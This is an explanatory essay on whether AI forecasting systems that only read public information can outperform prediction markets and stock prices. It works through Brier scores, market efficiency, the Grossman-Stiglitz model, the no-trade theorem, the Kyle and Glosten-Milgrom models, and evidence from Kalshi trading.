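# Whether AI forecasters can beat markets without gathering new information

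## Beating a market and gathering information: the terms of the question

An AI forecaster is a program that takes a question about the future, such as whether US inflation will exceed 3% next March, and returns a probability. Most run on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and most use publicly available material such as news, company filings, official statistics and past prices. Markets also produce forecasts, because when people stake money on inflation, elections or a company's earnings, their trades set a price that serves as an estimate. These estimates are hard to improve on. Whether a program that only reads public material can improve on them, and keep doing so, depends on how much of that material the price already reflects. It also depends on what "beating a market" means, because people use the phrase for two different achievements.

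### How a price becomes a forecast

A prediction market sells contracts on events. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) describes the contracts on Kalshi, the largest federally regulated prediction market in the United States. Each contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and every buyer needs a seller. Someone who buys at 60 cents either wins the 40 cents that the seller put up or loses the 60. Over many such purchases, the buyer breaks even if the events happen 60% of the time. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% should therefore buy, and one who thinks it is 50% should sell. This is why people often read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance.

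Reading a market price as a probability needs a justification, and Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, pointed out that nobody had derived one. He modelled traders who care only about expected winnings and stake a fixed budget on whichever side looks cheap to them. In that market, a price of 60 cents implies that 60% of traders put the chance above 60%, but their average belief could lie anywhere between 36% and 84%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, responded with a model in which traders dislike risk and so stake more the further their belief is from the price. If traders have logarithmic utility, a standard assumption about risk, and rich and poor traders hold similar beliefs, the price equals the average belief exactly. Under other assumptions, the gap was typically within a percentage point when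 beliefs were moderately spread, though it grew as prices neared 0 or 100 cents. The second model seems the better guide, because few people would stake their whole budget when their belief differs from the price by only one point.

Average belief can still be wrong, which can be tested against outcomes. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) gives the usual test, which counts a price of 0.30 as calibrated if about 30% of the contracts at that price win. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, examined more than 300,000 Kalshi prices and found that cheap contracts win less often than their prices imply. People who bought below 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small positive return. Economists call this pattern the favourite-longshot bias. The error also varies across markets and over time. *Decomposing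 Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which covers 353 million trades on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, treats calibration as dependent on the topic, the time left and the amount of trading. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) finds that Kalshi's sports prices are well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but poorly calibrated in the last ten minutes.

A market also does not always have a single price. In May 2025, six days before an inflation release, a Kalshi contract on monthly inflation above 0.3% cost 32 cents, and the opposite contract cost 72 cents. Buying both cost $1.04 and guaranteed a payout of only $1. The prices implied a probability between 28% and 32%, so a forecaster who was sure the probability was 30% could not expect to profit from buying either contract.

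A stock's price reflects all the payouts that investors expect a company's future earnings to allow, rather than the answer to a single question with a settlement date. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, summarize the modern theory as "price equals expected discounted payoff", where "discounted" means that investors value money less if it will arrive late or may not arrive. If a company is expected to earn and pay out $5 a share every year, and investors want a 10% annual return, the share is worth $50. News that raises the expected payout to $5.50 raises the value to $55, and anyone who buys before the price moves gains the difference.

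Competition for that difference is the idea behind market efficiency. Traders who see a good signal buy, and their buying, as Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains, lifts the price until it reflects the signal. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices "fully reflect" available information, and sorted the evidence by which information one has in mind:

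- In the weak form, prices reflect the history of past prices.
- In the semi-strong form, they also reflect everything obviously public, such as earnings announcements and stock splits.
- In the strong form, they reflect even what only insiders or other privileged groups know.

An efficient price can turn out badly wrong, because efficiency requires only that nobody can use the information in question to earn, on average, more than the normal return for the risk. Fama thought the weak and semi-strong forms fit the data of his time well, though he called the full hypothesis extreme and did not expect it to be literally true. The favourite-longshot bias on Kalshi looks like a small breach of the weak form, since a list of past prices and outcomes is enough to find it. Fama also wrote that disagreement about public facts is compatible with efficiency unless some investors can "consistently make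 better evaluations of available information" than the price implies. An AI forecaster that reads public documents and steadily makes money would be such an investor.

### More accurate, or richer

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) scored rain forecasts for the US Weather Bureau and added the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale ran from 0 to 2. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the halved version that is now common.

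Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they thought. A line of algebra shows why this one works. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself and is the same for every forecaster. The second is the penalty for missing the true chance, and it is zero only when f equals p. A Brier score means little by itself, because 0.15 may be poor on easy questions and excellent on hard ones. Forecasters need to be compared on the same questions, and a comparison with a market also needs the market price from the same moment as the forecast.

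Investors ask whether the profit was more than the risk deserved. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what the risks taken would normally earn. A fund that made 12% in a year when its stock market exposure alone would have earned 9% had an alpha of three percentage points. Calculating alpha requires a theory of what return is normal, so an apparent alpha may be the reward for a risk that the theory left out. The Sharpe ratio is cruder and requires less theory. MathWorld's *Sharpe Ratio* defines it as the return above that of a riskless investment, divided by the standard deviation of returns, which measures how widely they vary. It distinguishes a steady investment from a volatile one with the same average return.

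A bettor can profit against a bookmaker whose forecasts are more accurate. Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, imagine an event with a true chance of 60%, a bookmaker whose price implies 50%, and a bettor who believes 90%. The bettor is a much worse forecaster, with an expected Brier score of 0.33 against the bookmaker's 0.25. But the bettor's estimate is above the price, so the bettor buys, and paying 50 cents for something worth 60 returns 20% on average. To profit, the bettor only has to be on the correct side of the price, which the bookmaker has to quote for every event.

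How much the bettor stakes then matters a great deal. The Kelly criterion sizes each bet to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run, assuming the forecast is correct. A Kelly bettor who believed the chance was 90% would stake 80% of their wealth at that price, and if the true chance were 60%, their wealth would shrink by about a quarter per bet over a long series. Hubáček and Šír show that a Kelly bettor makes money only with a forecast closer to the truth than the price is, while a bettor who places small fixed stakes can profit from a less accurate one. The opposite case is more common. A forecast may be better than the price and still earn nothing, as with the inflation contract above, because the improvement is smaller than the cost of trading on it.

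### What an AI forecaster does with public information

A typical system splits the question into smaller ones and gives them to several copies of a language model. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a run of the system sold by the company FutureSearch, on whether a new philanthropic project would help to halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. Separate agents researched the biology of cold viruses, the project's timetable, whether people would use the products, and whether anyone could measure the result. The run took five minutes, used 212 sources, cost $8, and gave a probability of 7%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the hedge fund Bridgewater in more detail. Each agent searches the news, uses what it reads to choose its next search, and ends with a probability and the reasoning behind it. Single runs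 are erratic because an agent may miss a key article or rely on the wrong historical frequency. Averaging several runs removes much of this error, and works better than asking a model to weigh the answers and choose a final number, since models give too much weight to outliers. The Bridgewater system also has a supervising agent that looks for disagreements between runs and searches again to settle them. Language models give probabilities too close to 50%, perhaps 60% where 85% is right, so the last step is a statistical correction that moves them towards 0 or 1.

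None of these steps adds a fact to the public record. Public information here means anything an outsider could lawfully obtain at little or no charge. Recombination means producing a forecast only by finding, reading and weighing that information. Gathering new information means obtaining an observation that was not in the record until someone paid or worked to make it. In *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, Shimao (2026) begins his model of markets in which AI traders spread with two investors. One visits a supplier and discovers unexpectedly strong orders. The other has an AI model find a subtle pattern in reports that anyone can download. Both may profit, and both may move the same share price, but only the first has found a fact that was not already in the record.

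The two investors also have different costs. The visit has an acquisition cost in travel, time and the risk of learning nothing. The pattern has a processing cost for noticing, extracting and interpreting what is already public, and cheap AI might cut that cost sharply. Both investors then pay to trade, through fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the way their own orders move the price against them. Some purchased information is harder to classify. Anyone with the budget can buy satellite photographs of car parks, and they aren't secret, but they count as newly gathered because someone had to pay to take them.

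### One event, two signals

Suppose an event has even odds until a public signal, correct 70% of the time, indicates that it will happen. The chance is now 70%, but traders have read the signal carelessly and the contract trades at 60 cents. By the formula above, the price has an expected Brier score of 0.21 + 0.01, or 0.22. A forecaster who uses the signal perfectly says 70% and has an expected score of 0.21.

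Suppose someone now pays for a second, private signal that is independent of the public one and equally accurate. If it is also yes, the chance rises to about 84%. If it is no, the two signals cancel and the chance returns to 50%. The expected score across both cases is 0.181.

| What the forecaster uses | Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected profit on one contract, price at 60 cents | Same, price at 70 cents |
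|---|---|---|---|---|
| The price, at 60 cents | 60% | 0.220 | 0 | – |
| The public signal, used perfectly | 70% | 0.210 | 10 cents | 0 |
| The public and the private signal | 84% or 50% | 0.181 | 18.4 cents | 16.8 cents |

The profits leave out fees, and assume that the forecaster buys when the price is too low and sells when it is too high.

An accuracy ceiling is the accuracy of the best possible forecast from a given body of information, and 0.21 is the ceiling for the public signal. Of a hundred such events with a public signal of yes, seventy happen. A forecaster with only that signal cannot tell which seventy, so it must give all hundred the same probability, and 70% scores best. Having twenty copies of a language model debate the signal would not change this. The private signal divides the hundred events into two groups: 58, of which 49 happen, and 42, of which 21 happen.

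Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved that on any score that strictly rewards honest probabilities, no forecast computed from a fixed body of information does better on average than the true probability given that information. Adding information improves this best average score unless the new information leaves the forecast unchanged. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, reaches the same limit through information theory, using a logarithmic score, and divides a forecaster's expected loss into a part fixed by the information and a part due to the method. A better method can reduce the second part to zero but cannot reduce the first, because summarizing or reworking data cannot add information about the future.

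The theorem is proven, but it applies only when the information is fixed, so it limits AI forecasters less than it may seem to. An AI forecaster adds to that information if it runs another search or if its training included something relevant. Outside invented examples, nobody knows the true probability, so when a forecaster stops improving, it is hard to tell whether it has used all the information or reached the limit of its method. The public record is also far larger than what any trader has read, and the best forecasts it allows may be much more accurate than today's prices.

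The profit ceiling is the most that trading on a given body of information can earn when prices already reflect some or all of it. In the example, the first contract costs 60 cents and earns 10 cents on average. It is a poor bet alone because the standard deviation is 46 cents, which gives a Sharpe ratio of about 0.2, but a hundred unrelated bets like it would have a ratio of about 2. On this one event, the forecaster's own buying uses up the cheaper contracts. If 1,000 contracts are on sale at each whole cent from 60 to 69, buying them all on the public signal earns an expected profit of $550, and there is no more to earn at 70 cents. Bürgi and colleagues give Kalshi's fee as 7 cents times p(1 − p) for a contract at price p. With that fee, the forecaster would stop after the 68-cent contracts, with an expected profit of about $395.

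The accuracy ceiling of the public signal therefore stays at 0.21 whatever the price, while its profit ceiling falls from $550 to zero as others trade on it. At 70 cents the market is efficient in Fama's semi-strong sense, but the holder of the private signal can still profit. If she buys until the price reaches 84 cents, anyone can then match her forecast for free by looking at the price, but they can't profit from it.

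The dispute is over how much a program can profit by only recombining public information. One view, which goes back to the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980, is that prices soon absorb free information, so only those who pay for new observations make lasting profits. Another is that public information is costly to notice and interpret, so traders who can do that work at lower cost can still profit. A third is that such profits are possible today but will disappear as other traders adopt similar AI.

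## The case for a ceiling: Grossman and Stiglitz on costly information

If share prices already reflected everything anyone could find out about a company, an analyst who toured its factories would learn nothing she couldn't get from the price for free, so she would stop paying for the tours. Every other analyst would do the same, and prices would then have no research to reflect. But when nobody does research, the first person to do some can make a lot of money, so the tours would start again. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) concluded that when information is costly, a competitive market can only settle between these extremes. They called this "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", where prices are wrong by just enough for trading profits to cover the cost of the research.

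Grossman and Stiglitz were arguing against Fama's claim that prices fully reflect available information. Fama had listed free information as a sufficient condition for this, and they argued that it was also a necessary one. Balvers (2001), in *Information and Asset Pricing*, notes that Fama later accepted a weaker version of efficiency, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on it costs more than it earns. Grossman and Stiglitz's 1980 model shows where that point lies.

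### The model

The market has a safe asset and a risky one. At the end of the period, each unit of the risky asset pays

u = θ + ε

A trader can pay c to learn θ in advance, but nobody can learn ε in advance. For a toy company, θ might be the orders that shops have already placed for Christmas, and ε whatever happens to demand after that. All traders start out alike, and each decides whether to pay. The share who pay, λ, are the informed traders. The rest see only the price.

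The model assumes that traders have constant absolute risk aversion, written a, so the amount a trader would pay to avoid a particular gamble doesn't depend on her wealth. With a = 0.00001, she would pay about $500 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses her $10,000, whether she had $50,000 or $50 million. Few people behave this way, but the assumption allows an exact solution.

The supply of the risky asset, x, also varies at random. Balvers suggests thinking of this variation as coming from owners who have to sell because they need cash, whatever the asset is worth. Other traders cannot see how many of these noise traders are selling, so a high price may mean that informed traders have seen good news, or only that few owners needed cash that day.

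The uninformed traders have watched the market long enough to know the exact statistical relationship between prices and payoffs, and they use it to draw the best possible inference about the payoff from the price.

### How much the price leaves out

Each trader buys more when she expects a larger gain per unit and less when the risk is greater. Leaving interest aside, an informed trader facing a price P holds

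(θ − P) / (a · var(ε))

units, where var is the variance. An uninformed trader follows the same rule, but has to use her best guess of the payoff given the price, and faces a larger variance because she is less sure. The price settles where total demand equals supply. It rises with θ, because the informed buy on good news, and falls when supply is plentiful. Solving for it shows that someone who watches the price learns exactly as much as someone who watches

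w = θ − (a · var(ε) / λ) · (x − average x)

This is θ blurred by the random supply. The blur shrinks as λ grows, because more traders are then buying and selling on θ.

A trader deciding whether to pay for θ compares its cost with its benefit. Learning θ would cut the variance of the payoff from var(u | P), which is what remains after seeing the price, to var(ε). With these preferences, the most she would pay for that is

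(1 / 2a) · ln( var(u | P) / var(ε) )

If the benefit of having the information exceeds its cost, c, more traders buy it, uninformed traders can infer more of it from the price, and the benefit falls. Buying stops when the benefit equals c, so informed and uninformed traders do equally well.

The last step is to express this through the price. Let ρ be the correlation between the price and θ, so that ρ² (price informativeness) is the share of θ's variance that the price reveals. Let n = var(θ)/var(ε), which is larger when θ accounts for more of the payoff. The variance that remains after seeing the price is var(ε) + (1 − ρ²) · var(θ), so the ratio in the logarithm is 1 + n(1 − ρ²). Setting the benefit equal to c and rearranging gives

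1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

The left side is the share of θ's variance that stays hidden from anyone who doesn't pay.

With n = 1 and a = 0.00001, learning θ would be worth about $34,700 to a trader if the price revealed nothing. If the information costs $5,000 (ac = 0.05), traders buy it until the price leaves only 10.5% hidden, at which point it is worth exactly $5,000. If it costs $500, they buy it until the price leaves about 1% hidden. The number of buyers also depends on how much supply varies, and the table sets that variation so that 29% of traders buy at $5,000.

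| Cost of learning θ | ac | Share of θ's variance hidden | Share of traders who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.05 | 10.5% | 29% |
| $2,000 | 0.02 | 4.1% | 48% |
| $500 | 0.005 | 1.0% | 99% |

Just below $500 everyone buys. Cutting the cost further cannot make the price any more informative, since no uninformed traders are left to convert.

The amount of noise does not appear in the equation. When supply varies more, traders who haven't paid for the information can infer less from the price. That makes the information more valuable, so more traders buy it, and their trades make the price more informative. Grossman and Stiglitz found that the two effects cancel exactly. In the $5,000 market, doubling the standard deviation of supply would raise the share of traders who buy the information from 29% to 58% and still leave 10.5% hidden.

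A better signal always makes the price more informative, but it may attract more buyers or fewer. With the payoff's total variance held fixed and ac at 0.05, nobody buys the signal θ if it accounts for less than about 9.5% of that variance. Above that, the share of traders who buy it rises until θ accounts for about 31%, then falls, because traders who haven't bought the signal can learn so much of it from the price.

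Traders who tolerate more risk take larger positions, which also moves more of θ into the price. If everyone in the $5,000 market could bear a hundred times as much risk, only about 0.1% would stay hidden. Each buyer would still gain $5,000 before costs, because their positions would be much larger. Traders can therefore earn enough to cover the cost of a good deal of research from a gap in accuracy too small for most tests to detect.

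### What happens without noise

If supply never varies, the price reveals θ to everyone even when only a few traders are informed. Each informed trader could then stop paying for the information without changing the price, so they all stop. But once no one is informed, the next person to pay $5,000 gets information worth $34,700. No share of informed traders is stable, so the model has no equilibrium. Grossman and Stiglitz proved that this happens whenever the information would be worth its cost to the first buyer. They also showed that trade falls towards zero as the noise in supply does, because fewer traders are informed and the rest have nothing to disagree about, so a market with any running costs would close before the noise reached zero.

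Economists have since looked for ways research could be profitable without relying on noise. *The Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Muendler 2005) drops the assumption that every trader is too small to affect the price. It shows that a finite number of investors may still buy information when the price reveals everything, provided they hold similar portfolios and can change how much they invest overall. *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Vives 2014) instead lets the asset be worth different amounts to different traders, as a central bank loan is to banks with different needs. Each bank's research is then partly about its own position, which it cannot learn from the price alone, so it keeps paying for research as long as the banks' valuations are not too closely correlated. This result is little help with a Kalshi contract, because the contract pays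 every holder the same dollar.

*On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (Breugem, draft of May 2026) attributes the paradox to the assumed attitude to risk. It considers an asset that pays 1 or 0, much like a prediction market contract, and several groups of traders who each have a private signal. Independent signals combine by adding the logarithms of their odds. Under constant absolute risk aversion, the price averages these logarithms, so anyone who sees the price can work out the combined evidence. Under logarithmic utility, the price averages the probabilities, as in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, and this average loses information.

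To see how, suppose three equally wealthy traders start from even odds and receive independent signals. If each then estimates a 60% probability, the price is 60 cents and the combined evidence implies 77%. If their estimates are instead 20%, 70% and 90%, the price is still 60 cents, but the combined evidence implies 84%. Someone who sees only the price cannot distinguish the two cases, so another signal would still be useful to her.

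This arithmetic assumes that traders ignore the price when forming their beliefs. When they learn from it, Breugem finds numerically that much of the gap closes, but not all of it. In one case with three groups, two start at 88% and one at 12%, and all the evidence together implies 88%. After learning from the price, the group at 12% moves up to 67%, and the price settles at 79 cents. Because the price still doesn't reflect all the evidence when everyone is informed, information is worth buying if it is cheap enough, even without noise traders. The exception is when traders have constant absolute risk aversion, as Grossman and Stiglitz assumed.

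The arithmetic is sound, but the result with learning is less secure. Breugem marks the draft "Preliminary and Incomplete", and some of its figures conflict. At one level of risk aversion, the share of information that the price fails to reveal is 7.9% in one passage and 2.5% in another. A fully revealing price is another equilibrium of the model, and Breugem's argument for selecting the partially revealing one assumes continuity, which the draft does not prove. One example in the proofs also fails, because equal and opposite signals average to exactly 50%, though lopsided beliefs like those above make the same point. If the result holds, research can pay in more kinds of market than the 1980 model allows. The result doesn't help a trader who has no signal, because the price still reveals only part of what the others know.

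### From the model to a ceiling on AI forecasters

An AI forecaster that only recombines public information seems to be in the same position as the model's uninformed traders, who know the price and what everybody knows, but not θ. Better reasoning would not help it, because those traders already reason perfectly. In the market where θ costs $5,000, the variance of its forecast errors would be 10.5% larger than that of the informed traders. Its owner could close the gap by buying θ, but the gain from trading would only cover the $5,000. Simonian (2026), in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, a CFA Institute report on markets in the age of AI, describes the remaining mispricing as "just large enough to reward those who pay for information".

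This is the strongest argument for a ceiling, but it rests on several assumptions about the market.

The first is that free information is already in the price. On Balvers's reading of the 1980 paper, prices reflect all public information but only part of what is private. Laboratory evidence supports this. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) cites a study by Page and Siemroth (2021) of 664 experimental markets, in which prices incorporated almost all the public information but less than half of the private information. On those numbers, a forecaster that only recombines public information has very little left to find. But public information in a laboratory is usually a short statement that every participant can see, unlike a real company's public record.

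The second assumption is that traders without θ learn all they can from the price. Grossman and Stiglitz justify this by supposing that traders have seen many past prices and payoffs. That is reasonable for monthly inflation figures but much less so for a war or a new technology. Even where the record is long, real traders don't learn all they can, as the overpriced longshots on Kalshi show. A program that reasons better than they do could profit from their mistakes. But AI traders also make mistakes. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, AI agents traded with each other in a prediction market, and even the most capable models struggled when combining their information took more than two steps of reasoning about one another.

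The claim that trading gains do no more than repay the cost of information assumes that every trader faces the same cost. Suppose one small trader could learn θ for $500 while everyone else paid $5,000. The price would still leave 10.5% hidden, and she would be $4,500 better off each period than the others. If everyone's cost fell to $500, the price would adjust and her advantage would disappear. Traders who do no better than the informed can still earn money. In the model, uninformed traders are paid for taking on risk when noise traders need to sell, although that is a normal return and not alpha.

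The argument also takes the public record as given, but somebody has to pay to produce it. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, extend the logic of the 1980 paper to news. In their model, publishers earn their money from advertising to visitors, and AI systems give people the news without sending them to the publishers. Publishers then produce less, and the public can end up worse informed even if every article is true and AI makes it easier to find. Li (2025), in a *Discussion* of the paper, calls this "a modern echo of the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox", but notes that readers cannot tell how large the effect would be without calibrated numbers. If it is large, the accuracy ceiling for forecasts based on news would fall. Forecasts based on company filings and official statistics should be less affected, since advertising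 doesn't pay for those.

The most important assumption is that a program without new observations must lack θ. Grossman and Stiglitz say only that θ is "observable at a cost c". That could be the cost of acquiring information, such as the price of a factory tour, or equally the cost of processing it. Simonian applies the paradox to AI in the second sense, treating information processing as the cost that AI lowers. If extracting θ from ten thousand public filings takes $5,000 of analysts' time or computing, a program that does the work is an informed trader, and the price must let it earn enough to cover that expense. The 1980 model then puts a ceiling only on information that is free to obtain and understand.

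## How informed traders profit and who pays them

On a prediction market, every dollar one trader wins comes from someone else. In the stock market, shareholders can all gain when companies do well, but someone who buys just before good news gains what the seller gave up. An AI forecaster can therefore profit from public information only if people trade with it at prices that are bad for them. Grossman and Stiglitz assume such people exist by including random changes in supply in their model. Without them, it is hard to see why anyone would trade with a better-informed person.

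### A willing counterparty as evidence

In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) considered a grain trader with a private report on the state of the crop. They argued that if people trade only in the hope of a favourable bet, anyone willing to take the other side probably also has a reason to expect a gain, so the trader should trust the report less.

Their example is an even $1 bet on whether an event will happen. Chance picks a number from 1 to 5 that is related to the event, with these probabilities:

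| Number | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

One of the two people, Ann, would bet on the event and learns only whether the number is 1–2, 3–4 or 5. The other, Bob, would bet against it and learns only whether the number is 1, 2–3 or 4–5. Suppose the number is 3. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, which makes the event 67% likely. Bob knows only that it is 2 or 3, which makes the event 33% likely. They will bet with each other if each ignores the other's reasons for betting.

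But Bob would refuse if he knew the number was 1. So if Ann had learned "1 or 2" and Bob accepted, she could infer that the number was 2, which is bad for her, and she would refuse. By the same reasoning, Bob would refuse after learning "4 or 5". So when Ann has learned "3 or 4", Bob accepts only if the number is 3, where the odds are even. If they dislike risk even slightly, neither will bet.

The general result, known as the no-trade theorem, is that private information cannot make risk-averse traders trade if three conditions hold. They had already made every worthwhile trade before the information arrived, they agree on how to interpret evidence, and it is common knowledge that everyone accepts the trade. Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

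A public announcement leads to no further trade if and only if everyone agrees how much more likely it was under one outcome than under another. They may still disagree about the outcome, since they have already traded on that disagreement. A forecaster with only public information therefore has to interpret the evidence differently from its counterparty, and needs some reason to think its interpretation is better.

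People trade in enormous volume, so at least one of the theorem's conditions fails in practice. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, and *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* notes that most human subjects manage no more than two steps of reasoning about each other. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the theorem assumes traders can already calculate the equilibrium price, which leaves out how information gets into prices. The theorem still gives forecasters a reason to be cautious when they cannot say why the other side is trading.

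Informed traders are usually said to profit from people who aren't trading on information. Black (1986), in *Noise*, argued that some people trade because they enjoy it and others because they mistake noise for information. He also argued that trading on information the price already reflects is just like trading on noise. By that standard, an AI forecaster that buys after studying a widely read earnings report may itself be a noise trader.

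Dow and Gorton (2006), in *Noise Traders*, list other possible noise traders, including hedgers, who accept a poor price to reduce a risk, and fund managers who trade to make clients think they have found a profitable trade. They doubt that hedging explains much trading in a single company's shares, because hedgers could usually use other shares just as well, and they consider it an open question who the noise traders are. The question is easier to answer on prediction markets, where many people bet on sports or politics for fun.

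### How much one informed trader can earn

In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) worked out how an informed trader should use noise traders' orders to conceal his own. An asset's final value v has mean p₀ and standard deviation σv. One trader learns v in advance and orders x units. Noise traders together order a random amount u, with mean zero and standard deviation σu. Negative orders are sales. A market maker, a dealer who takes the other side of all the orders, sees only the total, y = x + u. Competition from other dealers keeps the market maker's average profit at zero, so the price equals the expected value of v given y.

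Suppose the price moves in proportion to total orders:

p = p₀ + λy

Here λ is the price impact of one unit. Since noise orders average zero, the informed trader expects a profit of

(v − p₀ − λx) · x

which is largest at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). A larger order would raise the price of every unit she buys by too much. The market maker anticipates this rule. Writing β for 1/(2λ), the best estimate of v from total orders has the slope

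λ = βσv² / (β²σv² + σu²)

and solving the two equations together gives

λ = σv / (2σu)

Her average profit is σv²/(4λ), which equals σvσu/2.

Her orders have a standard deviation of σu, the same as the noise. Half the variance in total orders therefore comes from her information, and observing the price reduces the variance of v by half. The remaining uncertainty lasts until the asset pays.

If a share has σv = $2 and noise orders have σu = 10,000 shares, each 100 shares ordered moves the price by 1 cent, and the informed trader makes $10,000 on average. When she learns that the share is worth $3 more than expected, she buys 15,000 shares, pushes the price up by about $1.50, and expects to make $22,500.

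If noise trading doubles, a given order is weaker evidence of informed trading, so it moves the price half as far. The informed trader can then order twice as much at the same expected price, which doubles her profit. The price remains as informative because her extra orders match the extra noise. Black expected more noise to make prices less efficient because informed traders limit the risk they take. Kyle assumes a trader who is indifferent to risk, and acknowledges that the result would not hold otherwise.

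Noise traders buy at prices their own orders have pushed up and sell at prices their orders have pushed down. This costs them σvσu/2 on average, exactly what the informed trader gains. Kadan and Manela (2026), in *The Value of Information*, used this equality to estimate what all informed traders in US shares can earn. They calculated noise traders' losses from how prices moved with order flow from 2003 to 2024, without having to identify the noise traders. Their estimate was about $13,700 per stock per day, or $3.5 million per stock per year, with more than three times the usual daily amount on earnings announcement days.

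Informed traders' estimated profits come to 0.04% of the market's value a year, while investors paid active managers 0.50% in fees. The estimate depends on informed traders spreading their orders smoothly over time, and it overstates their profits if market makers also earn a profit. It suggests a low ceiling on profits for the industry as a whole, but not for a single firm, which would make $3.5 billion a year if it earned $3.5 million on each of a thousand stocks.

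A forecaster with only public information won't know v exactly. *Flexible Information Acquisition in the Kyle Model* (2026) shows that the forecaster's best estimate can then take the place of v. Expected profit depends on how far that estimate typically lies from the market maker's. If both have drawn the same conclusions from the same filings, the distance is zero and so is the profit. If the forecaster can explain a tenth of the variance that the market maker leaves unexplained, the expected profit in the example is about $3,200, nearly a third of what a trader who knew v exactly would earn. A modest improvement on the market maker's estimate can therefore be quite profitable, as long as no competing trader has made it too.

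### Why buying costs more than selling brings in

Kyle's market maker sets a price after seeing the orders. On an exchange, market makers usually have to post prices first, and they risk adverse selection, in which the people who accept an offer tend to be those who know it is mispriced. Glosten and Milgrom (1985) showed in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* that this risk alone is enough to raise the ask, the market maker's selling price, above the bid, the market maker's buying price.

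Take a contract that pays $1 or nothing with equal odds. Traders arrive one at a time, and a share μ of them know the outcome. The rest buy or sell at random. Half of each group buys, so a share μ of buyers are informed. At an ask of A, the market maker loses 1 − A to each informed buyer and gains A − ½ on average from each of the others. Breaking even requires

μ(1 − A) = (1 − μ)(A − ½)

so the ask is (1 + μ)/2. The same calculation for sellers gives a bid of (1 − μ)/2.

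If 20% of traders are informed, the market maker sells at 60 cents and buys at 40. Of every 100 buyers, 20 know that the event will happen, and the other 80 are right half the time. The event is therefore 60% likely when someone asks to buy, so the market maker charges 60 cents.

A forecaster without private information faces the same quotes. To profit by accepting them, it must disagree with the midpoint by more than 10 percentage points and be right. If it correctly estimates 57%, it has no reason to buy at 60 cents. *The Only Game in Town* (Treynor, 1995) describes investors who believe that random trading breaks even, and conclude that trading on any information must do better. They forget the market maker's spread, which in this market costs a random buyer an average of 10 cents a contract.

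The forecaster could instead post its own bid, and with an estimate of 57% it might bid 44 cents, above the market maker's 40. Some of the people who sell to it will know that the event won't happen, so the contracts it buys are worth about 47 cents each on average, not 57. This drop illustrates the problem described by the no-trade theorem. The forecaster still makes about 3 cents per contract, because most of the sellers have no private information.

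### When the market maker has read the same documents

Glosten and Milgrom allow that their informed traders may simply be "particularly skillful in processing public information". An AI forecaster could be one of them, but only if the market maker hasn't processed the same information as well. Suppose the public evidence, properly read, makes the event 70% likely. If the market maker has missed this and quotes 40 and 60 cents, the forecaster can buy at 60 and expect to gain 10 cents. The market maker raises the quotes after each purchase, so a second contract costs 69 cents and a third 77. The forecaster stops after two, with an expected profit of 11 cents.

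If the market maker has read the evidence as well as the trader, the quotes start at 61 and 78 cents, and a trader who estimates 70% can't expect to profit at either price. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) explains, in a related model, that a market maker can adjust for a predictable change by moving the centre of the quotes without widening the gap between them.

The width of the spread is a poor guide to whether a forecaster is trading against a better-informed market maker. *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information* (Oberle and Berriaud, 2026) found that a better-informed market maker quoted a narrower spread and avoided more of the informed orders, while its competitors' average spreads stayed the same or narrowed. A narrow spread might therefore mean either that there are few informed traders or that the market maker has better information than the forecaster.

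Kalshi's records can be used to test these models because every contract settles and every trade shows which side accepted the other's offer. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) uses 41.6 million trades to compare contracts about one company or person with contracts on broad subjects such as inflation and stock indices. As both models predict, orders moved prices more on the contracts about one company or person, where a few people may know the answer, and the effect was almost entirely permanent.

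However, spreads there were only modestly wider, and the people posting offers earned 1.91 cents a contract, against 0.82 on the broad ones. Most held their positions until the contract paid, so a bad trade could cost them far more than a spread of a few cents would recover. Bettors overpaid for "yes", which made up for these losses. The people posting offers lost 23 cents on a losing contract and made 16 on a winning one, but they won 63% of the time.

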